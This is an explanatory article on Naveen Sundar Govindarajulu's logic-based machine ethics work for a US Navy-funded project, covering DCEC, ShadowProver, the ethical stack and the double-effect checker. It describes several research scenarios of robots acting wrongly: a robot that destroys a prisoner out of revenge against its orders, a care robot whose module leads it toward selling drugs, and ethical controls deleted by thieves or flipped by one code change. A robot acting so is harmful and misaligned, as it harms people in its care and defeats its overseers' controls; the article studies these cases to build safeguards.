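# Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu's work in the US Navy's project on moral competence in robots

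## The Navy project and Rensselaer's share of it

Moral Competence in Computational Architectures for Robots was a university research project on robots that can reason about right and wrong and act accordingly. The US Office of Naval Research (ONR) funded it from 2014. Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts University, led the project, with partners at Brown University and at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in Troy, New York. Rensselaer's share was the formal logic. Selmer Bringsjord, who directs the Rensselaer AI and Reasoning Lab (RAIR Lab), and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, a postdoctoral researcher there, designed most of it at the start.

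The universities announced the grant on 9 May 2014. It came through the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI), a Defense Department scheme for research across disciplines. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Rensselaer Professors Part of Team Funded To Teach Robots Right From Wrong* (2014) named Paul Bello as the ONR programme officer in charge. A few days later, Tucker (2014) reported in *Now The Military Is Going To Build Robots That Have Morals*, an article for the news site Defense One, that the grant was for $7.5 million over five years. The work apparently ran longer, since Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) thanked ONR for a six-year grant in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*.

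Bello already knew the Rensselaer approach well. The RAIR Lab's *Current Members* page lists him as an alumnus, with the year 2005, and he co-wrote *Toward a general logicist methodology for engineering ethically correct robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006), an early statement of the idea that the lab brought to the Navy project.

Accounts of who received the money differ. Tucker and the trade publication Naval Technology listed Yale and Georgetown as recipients alongside the other three universities. The project's page, which Scheutz's Human-Robot Interaction (HRI) Laboratory at Tufts maintains, also counts both in the team that won the award. According to the Rensselaer release, the investigators came from Tufts, Brown and Rensselaer, while Georgetown and Yale each supplied one consultant, the legal scholar John Mikhail from Georgetown and the philosopher Joshua Knobe from Yale.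 "Consultants" is the safer description because a footnote in the lab's first paper for the project also describes the two men that way.

### What each team was to do

In the Tufts announcement *Teaching robots right from wrong* (2014), Scheutz described moral competence as roughly the ability to learn, reason with, act on and talk about the laws and conventions that people mostly share. In *Moral Competence in Social Robots* (2014), Malle and Scheutz divided it into four components: a system of norms with the language to express them, moral cognition and emotion, moral decision and action, and moral communication. Logic applies most directly to the reasoning and the decisions, and much less to how a robot would learn its norms.

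Bertram Malle's group at Brown studied the human side of moral competence. In an interview with the university's Kevin Stacey, Malle said that his lab had searched sources ranging from thesauruses to everyday conversation for a basic moral vocabulary, and that it was starting to formalise a theory of how people assign blame. Once the engineers had a prototype, Brown would test whether people trusted the robot's judgments, found its explanations convincing and would leave a relative in its care.

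Tufts contributed DIARC (Distributed Integrated Affect, Reflection and Cognition), the software architecture that connects a robot's perception, language and action. The other teams' results were to be integrated into it. Rensselaer was to develop formal frameworks for human-level moral reasoning. Mei Si, a Rensselaer specialist in computational models of emotion, was to help express emotions such as vengefulness in logical terms.

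For the logic side of the project, the investigators promised on the project page to build an "unprecedented" hierarchy of formal systems for ethical reasoning, with a fast first level to flag morally charged situations and slower, more expressive levels above it. Language-understanding software would let people enter information into the upper levels in English, and language-generation software would turn the robot's proofs and arguments into explanations people could follow. The team would release these tools largely as open source, and the project would end in "rigorous, demanding demonstrations" of robots acting ethically amid shifting conditions, conflicting goals and competing values.

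This plan conflicted somewhat with Malle's view of the problem. Malle told Stacey that human moral competence is not one thing, and that it would be a grave mistake to hope to build a single moral module in a robot. He expected a distributed network of processes for perception, learning, decision and communication. The plan's stack of logics, which the rest of the robot consults when a moral question comes up, looks rather like a module. The two views can be reconciled if the stack does only the deliberate reasoning and other parts of DIARC do the rest, but then the robot's moral competence depends heavily on how well those parts supply the logic with facts.

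### Govindarajulu's position and credited role

Govindarajulu came to the project from automated theorem proving, the branch of computer science in which programs search for logical proofs. *Uncomputable Games* (July 2013), Govindarajulu's doctoral dissertation, which Bringsjord supervised, presented two games that turn the search for a proof into puzzles, so that people with no training in logic can find proofs by playing. The motive was that no algorithm can decide, for every formula of first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some"), whether it has a proof, so better hardware alone will never settle every case. The early test data covered only propositional logic, a much simpler system without "all" and "some", where untrained players found some proofs shorter than those of an automated prover.

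By the time of the announcement Govindarajulu was a postdoctoral researcher with Bringsjord. *Crowdsourcing Theorem Proving via Natural Games*, a 2016 workshop paper written with Bringsjord, lists Govindarajulu's affiliation as Yahoo in Sunnyvale, California. *Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks* (Savani, White and Govindarajulu, 2020), a paper on removing unfair bias from trained networks, lists the RAIR Lab again. The 2021 paper on mass shootings names Govindarajulu as Senior Research Scientist on the Navy grant, and the lab's alumni list now lists Govindarajulu as a machine learning engineer at Meta.

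The clearest statement of credit is a footnote in the lab's first paper for the project, *Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues, 2014). Lecture slides by Bringsjord and Giancola (2019), *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, reproduce the footnote. It credits the logic-based ethical engineering to Bringsjord and Govindarajulu, and distinguishes it from Scheutz's robotics, Si's work on emotion and Malle's psychology. Seven years after the 2014 paper, Bringsjord and colleagues wrote that Govindarajulu had "led on many fronts", including formalising ethical theories and writing the theorem prover ShadowProver and the planning program Spectra. Govindarajulu is a co-author of both papers, so these are the group's own accounts, though the second is easier to check because it names particular programs.

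Other people also worked on the project. According to the RAIR Lab, Bringsjord and John Licato, then a doctoral student, gave the lab's presentations at the project reviews of August and December 2014. Licato also compiled the lab's web page on the project. *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* (2018), a later paper from the grant, has Govindarajulu as first author, with Bringsjord, Rikhiya Ghosh and Vasanth Sarathy. Govindarajulu therefore did only part of Rensselaer's work for the Navy, but was more than an assistant on somebody else's design.

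### Deontic logic

The lab's approach is based on deontic logic, a family of formal logics for duties and permissions. Deontic logic extends ordinary logic with an operator, usually written O, for what ought to be true. If *p* stands for "the medicine arrives on time", then O*p* means it ought to arrive on time. The other moral notions follow from this one, with *p* forbidden if its opposite is obligatory (O not-*p*) and permitted if its opposite is not obligatory.

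A program can use such a language to derive what a code of conduct requires. *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic (2014)* gives a small example with two robots in a hospital. Under one ethical code, the first robot ought to end life support, and under another, the second robot ought to make sure that pain medication is not late. A theorem prover then checks four candidate codes, only one of which guarantees the best outcome. Bringsjord and colleagues had proposed in 2006 that this kind of check govern robots in general, so that a robot may perform only actions it can prove permissible in a deontic logic that humans have chosen.

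The simplest version, standard deontic logic, handles conflicting duties badly. One of its axioms rules out having both a duty to do something and a duty not to do it. Another principle makes whatever a duty logically entails a duty too. Suppose a robot ought to deliver medicine on time and also ought to treat a casualty, but treating the casualty makes on-time delivery impossible. The duty to treat then entails a duty not to deliver on time, which contradicts the first duty. In classical logic, a program can derive anything from a contradiction, so the robot's proofs become worthless when it has to choose between the duties. A usable logic has to attach conditions to duties, rank them, or find a way to satisfy both.

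### The robot medic and the ethical stack

The Rensselaer release illustrated the problem with a robot medic whose general job is to help wounded American soldiers on the battlefield. On a special assignment to take urgently needed medication to a nearby field hospital, it meets a Marine with a fractured femur and must decide whether to delay the mission to help. If it stops, it finds that without traction, a steady pull on the broken leg, internal bleeding in the thigh could kill the Marine. Traction will also cause intense pain, so the robot must decide whether it may inflict that pain.

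The release leaves both questions open. Bringsjord argued that nobody can write down in advance a finite set of rules for every situation in war, so an autonomous robot must be able to reason on the spot. But deep reasoning takes time, and most of what a robot does raises no moral question. So the lab proposed the ethical stack, four layers of reasoning that run from fast and shallow to slow and expressive. The pages that Bringsjord and Giancola reproduce describe how the stack should work, and the medic can illustrate each step.

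Information from DIARC first enters a layer of fast, shallow checks. The layer is modeled on the Unstructured Information Management Architecture, a framework for connecting separate analysis programs that was the basis of Watson, the IBM system that beat the best human *Jeopardy!* players in 2011. The data formats at this level can express little, but a computer can process them quickly. While the medic drives along an empty road, the checks flag nothing. When its sensors report a wounded Marine, the combination of an injury and a standing order should be enough to flag the input as needing deliberate ethical reasoning, which sends the problem up to the second layer.

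The second layer combines reasoning by analogy with deduction. It searches for an earlier decision in a similar situation and tries to apply the answer to the current one. Perhaps a medic once interrupted a routine supply run to splint a leg, and its superiors approved. The injuries are similar but the cargo is not, because this time patients at the hospital urgently need it. There may be better precedents on the question of pain, since medics often have to hurt people to treat them. The third layer takes over only if the second reaches no confident conclusion.

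This third layer uses the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC), the lab's own logic for what agents know, believe, intend and ought to do over time. Here the program tries to prove what follows from the facts and the duties, rather than looking for similar cases. DCEC ties each obligation to an agent, a time and a condition, so it can express more than the operator O alone. Suppose the medic knows that the hospital's stock will last another hour and that traction takes ten minutes. It could then prove that the order and the duty of care are compatible, which would resolve the dilemma. If the stock has already run out, the proof needs a further principle about which duty takes priority, and people must have supplied that principle beforehand.

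The last layer adds counterfactual conditionals to DCEC, statements about what would have happened if things had been different. The material conditional, the "if ... then" of ordinary formal logic, cannot express them because it counts as true whenever its first half is false. Once the medic has applied traction, "if it had not, the Marine would have died" and "if it had not, the Marine would have lived" would both count as true. Only the first justifies the traction, and a robot that has to explain its actions must be able to tell them apart. Bringsjord and his co-authors held that sophisticated moral reasoning always ultimately needs counterfactual conditionals, and pointed out that even the trolley problem, in which saving several people from a runaway train means that one other person dies, requires them.

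They described the first two handovers fairly exactly. A flag starts the second layer, and a lack of confidence starts the third. For the handover from the third layer to the fourth, they gave only the general rule that the system applies increasingly sophisticated reasoning until it has a solution. The solution then goes back to DIARC, which can act on it by having the medic either stop and apply traction or drive on.

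The design is efficient because the robot uses slow reasoning only when it needs to, but it depends heavily on the quick check in the first layer. If that check fails to recognise a morally charged situation, the situation never reaches the three better layers. An injured Marine in the road is an easy case for such a check, but a harmlessly worded order with harmful effects would be much harder. The second layer carries a similar risk, because the robot would also end the search too early if it were confident in a mistaken analogy.

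In 2014 the stack was still at an early stage. Its designers described it as a new system, under joint development with Tufts, that was meant to integrate with DIARC, and they said that explaining the four layers in detail was outside the scope of their paper. They had something more limited ready for that month's conference in Chicago, a demonstration in which one robot gives in to the temptation of revenge and another resists it.

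## The logic, its theorem prover and the robot demonstrations

The revenge demonstration relied on DCEC, the logic in the third layer of the ethical stack. DCEC builds on the event calculus, an older formalism for describing how events change the world. It belongs to the family of "cognitive calculi" that Konstantine Arkoudas and Bringsjord introduced in 2008. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu wrote the formal specification of DCEC in 2013, and the RAIR Lab names them as its primary personnel.

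### Events, knowledge and obligation

*On Zeno-like Behaviors in the Event Calculus with Goal-directed Answer Set Programming* (2026) defines the three basic notions of the event calculus: an event is an action that may occur in the world, a fluent is a property that varies over time, and a timepoint is an instant. DCEC calls a timepoint a "moment". The formula *happens(e, t)* means that event *e* occurs at moment *t*, and *holds(f, t)* means that fluent *f* is true at that moment. Other formulas record that an event starts or ends a fluent. A fluent then holds at a given moment if an earlier event started it and nothing has ended it since. If a medic splints a leg at noon and nobody removes the splint, a program can derive that the leg is still in a splint at one o'clock.

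DCEC adds agents, the types of action they can perform, and operators for their states of mind. K(*a*, *t*, φ) means "agent *a* knows at time *t* that φ". Here φ can be any formula, including one about knowledge, so the logic can express that a medic knows that its commander knows about a wounded soldier. Belief (B), desire (D), intention (I) and perception (P) follow the same pattern. Other operators represent what one agent tells another and common knowledge, which means that everybody knows something, knows that everybody knows it, and so on.

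The obligation operator is written O(*a*, *t*, φ, ψ), which means that at time *t*, agent *a* ought to see to ψ if φ holds. For the robot medic, φ might be "a soldier has a fractured femur" and ψ "the medic applies traction".

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord stated in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) that this conditional version blocks the standard list of contradictions produced by the O operator of standard deontic logic. However, two obligations can still require incompatible actions if the conditions of both are true.

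Rules of inference connect the operators. An agent knows whatever it perceives and believes whatever it knows, and whatever it knows is true. If one agent tells another that φ, the hearer comes to believe that the speaker believes φ, but need not believe φ itself. The most important rule for ethics turns obligations into intentions. If an agent believes φ, believes that it ought to do ψ when φ holds, and actually has that obligation, then it intends ψ.

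Under another rule, agents know every logical consequence of what they know. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord granted that people don't, but defended the idealisation as a model of deliberate agents such as organisations. A robot with seconds to decide is more like a person, because it can act only on consequences it has had time to derive.

Many logics of knowledge and duty define their operators using possible worlds. In these logics, an agent knows φ if φ is true in every world consistent with its information. DCEC defines each operator by the rules for using it in a proof, without possible worlds. This makes the logic easy to extend, since a new operator needs only its own rules. But the designers have no independent model for testing a new rule, so they must judge it by the conclusions it leads to.

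### The knife example

A simpler design would treat "knows" as an ordinary predicate of first-order logic, like "owns" or "is taller than". Govindarajulu and Bringsjord showed in five lines why this fails (the example leaves out the time):

1. K(*a*, Killer(owner(knife))). Agent *a* knows that the owner of the knife is the killer.
2. ¬K(*a*, Killer(Moe)). Agent *a* does not know that Moe is the killer.
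3. Moe = owner(knife). Moe is the owner of the knife.
4. K(*a*, Killer(Moe)). Agent *a* knows that Moe is the killer, by lines 1 and 3.
5. Contradiction, by lines 2 and 4.

The three premises can all be true, since a detective may have worked out that whoever owns the knife is the killer without yet knowing who owns it. The mistake comes in line 4, because first-order logic allows replacing a name with another name for the same thing. This substitution is safe in "the owner of the knife is tall", but not inside a statement about what somebody knows.

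Logicians call a language extensional if such replacements are always safe in it, and they call operators such as "knows", "believes" and "ought" intensional. The same problem affects a robot's duties, because a robot may know that it must not harm prisoners without knowing that the figure in front of it is a prisoner. Its software has to represent those two facts separately. The RAIR Lab also considered more complicated ways of encoding belief in first-order logic and concluded that they all seem to fail.

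### How ShadowProver works

The great advantage of first-order logic is that programmers have spent decades building fast theorem provers for it. With ShadowProver, Govindarajulu tried to use that speed without producing the knife contradiction.

There are two more obvious ways to do so. One is to write the modal operators as ordinary predicates, which is the fastest method but permits the inference in line 4. The other is to describe DCEC's whole proof system in first-order logic, so that the first-order prover reasons *about* DCEC proofs step by step. This gives correct results, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord called it "excruciatingly slow".

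ShadowProver instead alternates between ordinary and modal reasoning. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, set out the procedure for a small fragment of DCEC with operators for belief, obligation and goals:

1. Replace each modal formula with a plain symbol that has no internal parts. This symbol is the formula's shadow, and each distinct formula has its own.
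2. Give the result to an ordinary first-order prover, in this case an existing program named SNARK. If it finds a proof, stop.
3. If it does not, return to the original formulas and derive whatever the modal rules allow. This includes reasoning forward inside each agent's beliefs, as if they were a separate problem.
4. If this produces nothing new, report failure. Otherwise, add the new formulas to the premises and start again.

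In the knife example, "*a* knows that the owner of the knife is the killer" becomes a symbol such as *P*, and "*a* knows that Moe is the killer" becomes *Q*. The premises are now *P*, not-*Q*, and "Moe is the owner of the knife". Because *P* no longer contains the phrase "the owner of the knife", the first-order prover cannot use the identity to substitute Moe into *P* and derive the contradiction.

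A second example shows why the loop is necessary. Suppose John believes "happy" and also believes "smiling", and the program has to prove that he believes "happy and smiling". On the first pass, the three belief statements are unrelated symbols to SNARK, so it finds no proof. ShadowProver then combines the two statements inside John's beliefs and adds the result to the premises. On the second pass, the goal is already among the premises.

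As of 2019, Govindarajulu and colleagues had not yet proved that the algorithm is sound and complete. A sound prover returns only valid proofs, and a complete one finds a proof whenever one exists. Soundness is more urgent for a robot, since an invalid proof could approve a forbidden action. Incompleteness can also cause harm, because a robot medic that acts only on proof will leave the soldier untreated if it fails to find one.

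They also had not compared their prover with others because, they said, no similar reasoning system for DCEC existed. They planned to isolate parts of the logic on which a fair test would be possible. Even a perfect prover could not guarantee an answer in time, because DCEC contains first-order logic, and no algorithm can settle every case in first-order logic.

### Weakness of will in a robot

Bringsjord and colleagues presented *Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof* in Chicago on 23 and 24 May 2014. Govindarajulu was the second of the four authors, who also included Dan Thero and Mei Si. The paper is about akrasia, or weakness of will, which is acting on a desire against one's own belief about what one ought to do. Bringsjord and his colleagues held that only persons can suffer from akrasia in the full sense, but that a badly engineered robot could have a purely "intellectual"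 version of it.

Their definition, which draws on Augustine, has eight conditions. The pages that Bringsjord and Giancola reproduce give them in full, and they fall into four groups:

- **The conflict (conditions 1 and 2).** The agent believes that it ought to do one thing, and desires to do another, forbidden thing.
- **The incompatibility (3 and 4).** Doing the forbidden thing rules out doing the obligatory one, and the agent knows this.
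- **The act (5 to 7).** When the time comes, the desire overrides the belief. The agent does the forbidden thing, and does it because of the desire.
- **The regret (8).** At some later time, the agent believes that it ought to have done the obligatory thing instead.

Govindarajulu and his co-authors translated these conditions into DCEC. "Because of the desire" was the hardest to express, and they handled it with two tests outside the logic. It must be possible to prove that the agent performs the action when the desire is among the premises, but not when the desire is removed. This is a reasonable test of causation when there is one motive, but less so when there are several. A robot that wanted revenge and also had an independent reason to attack would be classified as not akratic, because the attack could be proved without the desire for revenge.

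They described condition 5 as "humbling" because they had no way to capture the surge of emotion that people feel when they give in to temptation. The formal version requires only that the agent intends the forbidden action and does not intend the obligatory one. This is hard to reconcile with the rule that turns duties into intentions. If the robot has the duty, and believes at that moment that it has the duty and that the duty's condition holds, the rule makes it intend to do its duty, but the definition requires that intention to be absent. An akratic robot would therefore have to lack one of the rule's premises or run on contradictory software.

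The demonstration applies the definition to revenge against a prisoner. The paper's introduction mentions a pair of real robots, but its demonstration section follows only one moral agent, a Nao humanoid robot named Robert, through two sequences. The other robot is presumably the prisoner, an enemy machine called a sparkbot. Sparkbots have knocked Robert over and damaged it, so it has a standing desire to destroy them. Its orders are to detain any sparkbot it meets and hold it unharmed.

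In the first sequence, Robert captures a sparkbot and proves that it ought not to destroy the prisoner, but does so anyway out of a desire for revenge. In the second, Robert has the same desire but resists, because the ethical stack now controls it at the operating-system level. According to the RAIR Lab, which used ShadowProver for the demonstration, resisting also takes counterfactual reasoning, because the robot has to work out that if it had hurt the prisoner, it would have committed an akratic act.

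In the paper's scenario, Robert became vengeful by accident. It began as a rescue robot with a software module for self-defence, which caused no trouble by itself. Its handlers later gave it the job of guarding detainees and installed a second module, after somebody had "shown" that this one was safe too. Testing modules one at a time is therefore not enough, a lesson that applies well beyond robots that reason in logic. The authors allowed the modules to be neural networks, reasoning that any program can in principle be described formally. In practice, writing an accurate logical description of a neural network would be a large task.

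A scripted demonstration like this can show that the definition works as a piece of logic, and that a controller can stop an action that a programmed desire would otherwise cause. It is weak evidence about how a robot would behave in a situation its designers had not prepared. The authors stipulated the injury, the desire and the order, and Robert held back in the second sequence because they had connected the ethical stack. On a battlefield, the robot would first have to recognise that the machine or person in front of it was now a prisoner, a step the authors assumed in the demonstration.

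### One medical kit for two soldiers

The lab staged another dilemma in PAGI World, its two-dimensional simulator for testing artificial agents. A robot has a duty to give a health pack to every injured soldier, but it has only one pack and finds two injured soldiers. The idea came partly from an experiment by Alan Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu, in which a robot with a very simple ethical rule had to choose which of two humans to save, but became stuck, and both "died".

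The RAIR Lab's robot uses DCEC to recognise that it cannot fulfil both duties as they stand. It then looks for a creative solution, such as dividing the kit in half, and adopts one that satisfies the duties well enough. If there is none, the robot forces itself to choose. This deals with the paralysis, which was the main aim, but does much less to settle the moral question. The lab's description gives no principle for choosing between the soldiers, and half a medical kit may save neither of them. The lab does not name the individuals behind this demonstration, so it cannot be credited to Govindarajulu in particular.

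### The robot that heard itself speak

Govindarajulu's part in the work on self-consciousness is easier to trace, and it began before the Navy project. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord had already programmed a simulated robot named Cogito to pass the mirror test, in which an animal shows that it recognises its own reflection. Cogito sees another agent copy two of its movements as it makes them, and concludes that the agent is its reflection. It then sees a red mark on the reflection's head, infers that its own head has one too, and wipes the mark off.

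In *Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness* (2015), Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues attempted a harder test from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Govindarajulu was the third of the paper's five authors, who thanked ONR for the MURI grant. In the test, three robots each receive one of five pills. Two of the pills make a robot unable to speak, and the other three do nothing. A person then asks the robots which kind they received.

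The lab ran the test on three Nao robots, with a tap on the head in place of a pill. The lab had muted two of them beforehand, but their software had no information about this. When the tester asked "Which pill did you receive?", each robot tried to prove that it had not received a silencing pill, failed, and attempted to say "I don't know". Only the unmuted robot made a sound. It detected its own voice, added this fact to its knowledge and tried the proof again. This time it could prove that it had not taken the silencing pill, because a robot that has taken it cannot speak. It then apologised and said that it now knew the answer.

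The logic is short, and the programmers supplied much of the rest. In an earlier run in PAGI World, they gave the robot the statement "I said 'I don't know'" directly as a formula because their prover did not yet handle the perception operator. A person also had to type the question again to start the second proof. The robots began with the rules of the test in DCEC, including a version of the key inference step that the authors chose to make this proof easier.

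The test isolates the difference between "robot R3 spoke" and "I spoke". DCEC has a special notation for such first-person statements. Bringsjord and colleagues considered them essential to moral competence, because an agent must know what it *itself* ought to do and be able to discuss whether it is to blame. They did not claim that the robots were conscious. Bringsjord holds that no machine can be, though some of his co-authors may disagree, according to the paper.

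### The tools and their present state

By the middle of the project, the RAIR Lab had released three main tools for DCEC. ShadowProver, written in Lisp, is credited to Govindarajulu and Anders Maraviglia. Talos, a separate DCEC prover, builds on an existing first-order prover, SPASS, and runs over the web. The third tool is a parser that translates Controlled English, a restricted form of English with a fixed grammar, into DCEC formulas.

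Other items on the same list were unfinished. The lab marked a parser for ordinary English as "coming soon" and was still developing a dataset of formulas with their English equivalents, a system for reasoning about uncertainty, and a set of reusable proof methods. The parser mattered most for the Navy's purposes, because the project had promised that people could enter information in English, and soldiers give orders in ordinary English rather than Controlled English.

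The lab's project page described ShadowProver as the older of the two provers, but its development lasted longer. Govindarajulu released a Java version in 2017, and by 2019 it had a Python interface and worked inside HyperSlate, the lab's software for building proofs. As of August 2026, the RAIR Lab still listed DCEC, ShadowProver and Talos among its projects, and it listed the Navy project among its past ones.

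Later papers took up some of the gaps. *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) considers how an artificial agent should decide an ethical problem when other agents send it inconsistent reports. The RAIR Lab's publication list (2022) includes a paper by Giancola and Bringsjord on explaining modal proofs in plain language, which the project had also originally promised. Its title begins with "Toward", which suggests that the work was not complete. *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception* (Bringsjord, Giancola and colleagues, 2024) deals with agents whose perception is unreliable, which the 2014 demonstration had left out. Govindarajulu was one of its seven authors.

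Logicians outside the lab still use possible worlds to model obligation, an approach that DCEC rejects. *Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) uses them to add obligations to the situation calculus, another formalism for actions and their effects. According to the paper, others had already done this for knowledge, but nobody had fully done it for obligation.

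## Two methods for checking what a robot does

A robot with a good theorem prover can still do wrong if other software bypasses the prover, or if the prover applies a poor principle. In 2015, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord addressed the first problem with an ethical substrate, a layer in the robot's operating system that must approve everything the robot does. In 2017, they addressed the second by automating the doctrine of double effect, a principle about when a good purpose can excuse a harmful side effect. Govindarajulu was the first author both times.

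ONR supported both papers. In the book chapter *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems* (2015), Govindarajulu and Bringsjord credited their work on the ethical stack to ONR's MURI grant, so the chapter belongs at least partly to the Navy project. The 2017 double-effect paper probably belongs to it too. They thanked ONR there without naming a grant, but in *Strength Factors*, a workshop paper on uncertainty from the same year, they thanked ONR for a project called "Making Morally Competent Robots", which is probably the Navy project under a looser title. The Tufts HRI Lab's publication list includes neither the chapter nor the double-effect paper.

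### The ethical substrate

The chapter's central requirement is that every robot operating system include an ethical substrate between the robot's sensors and motors and any higher-level reasoning software, even if that software has ethical controls of its own. Ideally, the substrate would also have to certify the change whenever somebody adds, updates or deletes a software module. The idea came partly from the security checks in ordinary operating systems, but more directly from researchers' recent success in proving mathematically that the kernel, the core of an operating system, has certain desirable properties.

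One argument for the requirement is that robots can be stolen. Suppose NATO gives all its military robots excellent ethical controls but installs them above the operating system. A well-funded terrorist group could steal a robot, delete the controls and still have a working military robot. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord compared such controls to the speed limiters in many cars, which owners can disable without making the car harder to drive. They wrote that this trivial re-engineering would not be possible with a substrate.

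They stipulated this last point without explaining how to achieve it. A group with the money to steal and reprogram a military robot might also be able to replace its operating system, unless the hardware runs only approved software. The substrate would make misuse harder, but the chapter gives no reason to think it would prevent it.

The other argument concerns honest mistakes. In a story set in 2084, a healthcare company installs a "deep empathy" module named COLT in its hospital robots after an executive judges that it poses no ethical risk. One robot cares for a man who is dying of leukaemia and has a six-year-old daughter. The robot comes across a television drama in which a chemistry teacher with cancer makes and sells methamphetamine to provide for his family. COLT concludes that this is right and instructs the robot to do the same.

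The chapter then works through a simplified version in standard deontic logic. The robot has COLT and a second module, GEN, which gathers general information about the world. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. The robot ought to take care of the patient's needs (from COLT).
2. The patient needs money (from GEN).
3. If the robot takes care of the needs of a patient who needs money, it gives the patient money (from the robot's own knowledge). So it gives the patient money.
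4. If it gives money, it must have money (the robot's knowledge).
5. If it has money, it got it by selling drugs or by some other, legal activity (the robot's knowledge).
6. No other legal activity is open to it (from GEN).
7. So the robot sells drugs (by lines 5 and 6).
8. Selling drugs is an illegal act (the robot's knowledge).
9. Illegal acts are forbidden (from the robot's designers). This contradicts the duty in line 1, which the robot can fulfil only by an illegal act.

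In standard deontic logic, a duty to do something is also a duty to do whatever that entails, so the duty of care becomes a duty to break the law. This holds only for what follows by logic alone, so the example has to treat the robot's factual knowledge as fixed. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord found the contradiction with SNARK, the first-order prover that ShadowProver also uses.

Checking one module at a time misses it. Each check combines the robot's general knowledge with one module's duties, prohibitions and knowledge. COLT's check includes line 1 but neither of GEN's facts, so it doesn't derive the robot's need to raise money. GEN's check includes both facts but not COLT's duty. Neither check includes the prohibition in line 9, because it belongs to the robot as a whole. The robot's knowledge also lists the act of caring for the patient as a plain fact, so GEN's check can derive the drug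 sale. It still reports no problem, because none of its premises forbids an illegal act.

This example supports checking all the modules and the robot's own rules together. It doesn't show that the check has to be in the operating system, because a higher-level program could combine the same premises. Only the argument about theft and the risk that somebody installs a module without running the check support putting it in the operating system.

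The substrate also relies on an accurate description of each module. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord let a module use any method, even "throwing darts at a wall", as long as it comes with a list of what it treats as obligatory, optional or forbidden, and a description of what it knows and can do. If COLT's makers left out the duty in line 1, the substrate would find nothing wrong either.

When the substrate finds a contradiction during installation, it can reject the new module or try to repair the software by altering the modules as little as needed to make the premises consistent. The chapter suggests measuring this by the number of changes. In the care-robot case, however, deleting COLT's duty and deleting the ban on illegal acts each count as one change, so a repair program would need a further rule to protect the robot's ethical principles.

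The authors acknowledged that they were far from building any of this. Their own ethical stack doesn't meet the requirement, because DIARC uses it only when a situation seems ethically charged, whereas the substrate would have to approve every plan and every software change. They still considered the stack satisfactory for military use in the near term. They also had no access to healthcare or military robots at the operating-system level (the Nao robots in the revenge demonstration were neither). Somebody would also have to prove that the substrate itself works correctly, and very few people have the training to do that. They hoped that games for non-experts, like those in Govindarajulu's dissertation, could help with the shortage.

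Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, doubted that engineering can prevent misuse. In experiments with two Nao robots, they turned a helpful robot into a competitive or an aggressive one by changing a single line of code. A robot has to predict what people will do and what they want in order to help them, and it can use the same predictions to exploit them. Vanderelst and Winfield considered making robots confirm their ethical rules with a secure server before they can operate, but thought this unlikely to stop a determined designer or hacker. They concluded that preventing unethical robots requires regulation and law.

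Their objection is strongest in the case of manufacturers, because the company that builds the robot also writes the substrate. A substrate could still stop a hospital's technicians, and perhaps a thief with limited skills, from installing COLT. The two proposals are compatible, though, because a law could require manufacturers to include a substrate.

### The doctrine of double effect as a test

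A substrate needs a standard for approving actions, and a ban on all harm would be too strict for a robot medic that has to hurt its patients. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of a good end, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord required five conditions for an action to comply with the doctrine:

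1. The action is not forbidden in itself.
2. Its net benefit exceeds a set positive threshold.
3. The agent intends good effects and none of the bad ones.
4. The bad effects are not a means to the good effects.
5. If there are bad effects, the agent would rather be in a different situation, where it did not have to perform the action.

The formal version in the 2017 paper covers the first four conditions. It makes the third somewhat more precise by requiring that the agent intend at least one good effect, and that the action still pass the second condition when unintended good effects are left out of the sum. A robot therefore cannot justify a large harm with benefits it did not intend.

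The fourth condition is the hardest to automate. To find out whether a harm is a means, the program removes every statement that mentions an entity involved in the harm, and then works out whether the good effect still comes about. If it does, the harm was only a side effect. (The printed formula keeps the removed statements and discards the rest, and the formula for the first condition contains a stray negation, so the authors' explanations in words are the better guide to both.)

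They tested this on two trolley problems in which a runaway trolley is heading towards two people who cannot move out of the way. In the first, the agent can switch the trolley to another track, where it will kill one person. In the second, there is no switch, but the agent can push a person in front of the trolley, which will stop it and kill that person.

Each death has a value of −1 and everything else has a value of 0. Each action averts two deaths and causes one, so counting each death once gives a net benefit of 1, which is above the threshold of 0.5. The printed sum covers only conditions that the action starts or ends, so the program presumably gets the value of the averted deaths by simulating each case with and without the action.

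The two cases differ only in the fourth condition. In the first case, if the program removes the person on the side track, the switched trolley still misses the other two, so the death is a side effect and switching is allowed. In the second case, if it removes the pushed person, nothing stops the trolley and the two people die, so the victim is a means of saving them and the program refuses the push.

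| | Switching | Pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas describing the case | 39 | 38 |
| Simulation without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulation with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Check of the fourth condition | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |
| Result | allowed | refused |

ShadowProver needed another 0.57 seconds to check the first and third conditions for both cases together, so the whole decision about switching takes between two and three seconds. That is reasonable for a first program, but these worlds are tiny and have no uncertainty, and the authors expected efficiency problems in larger ones.

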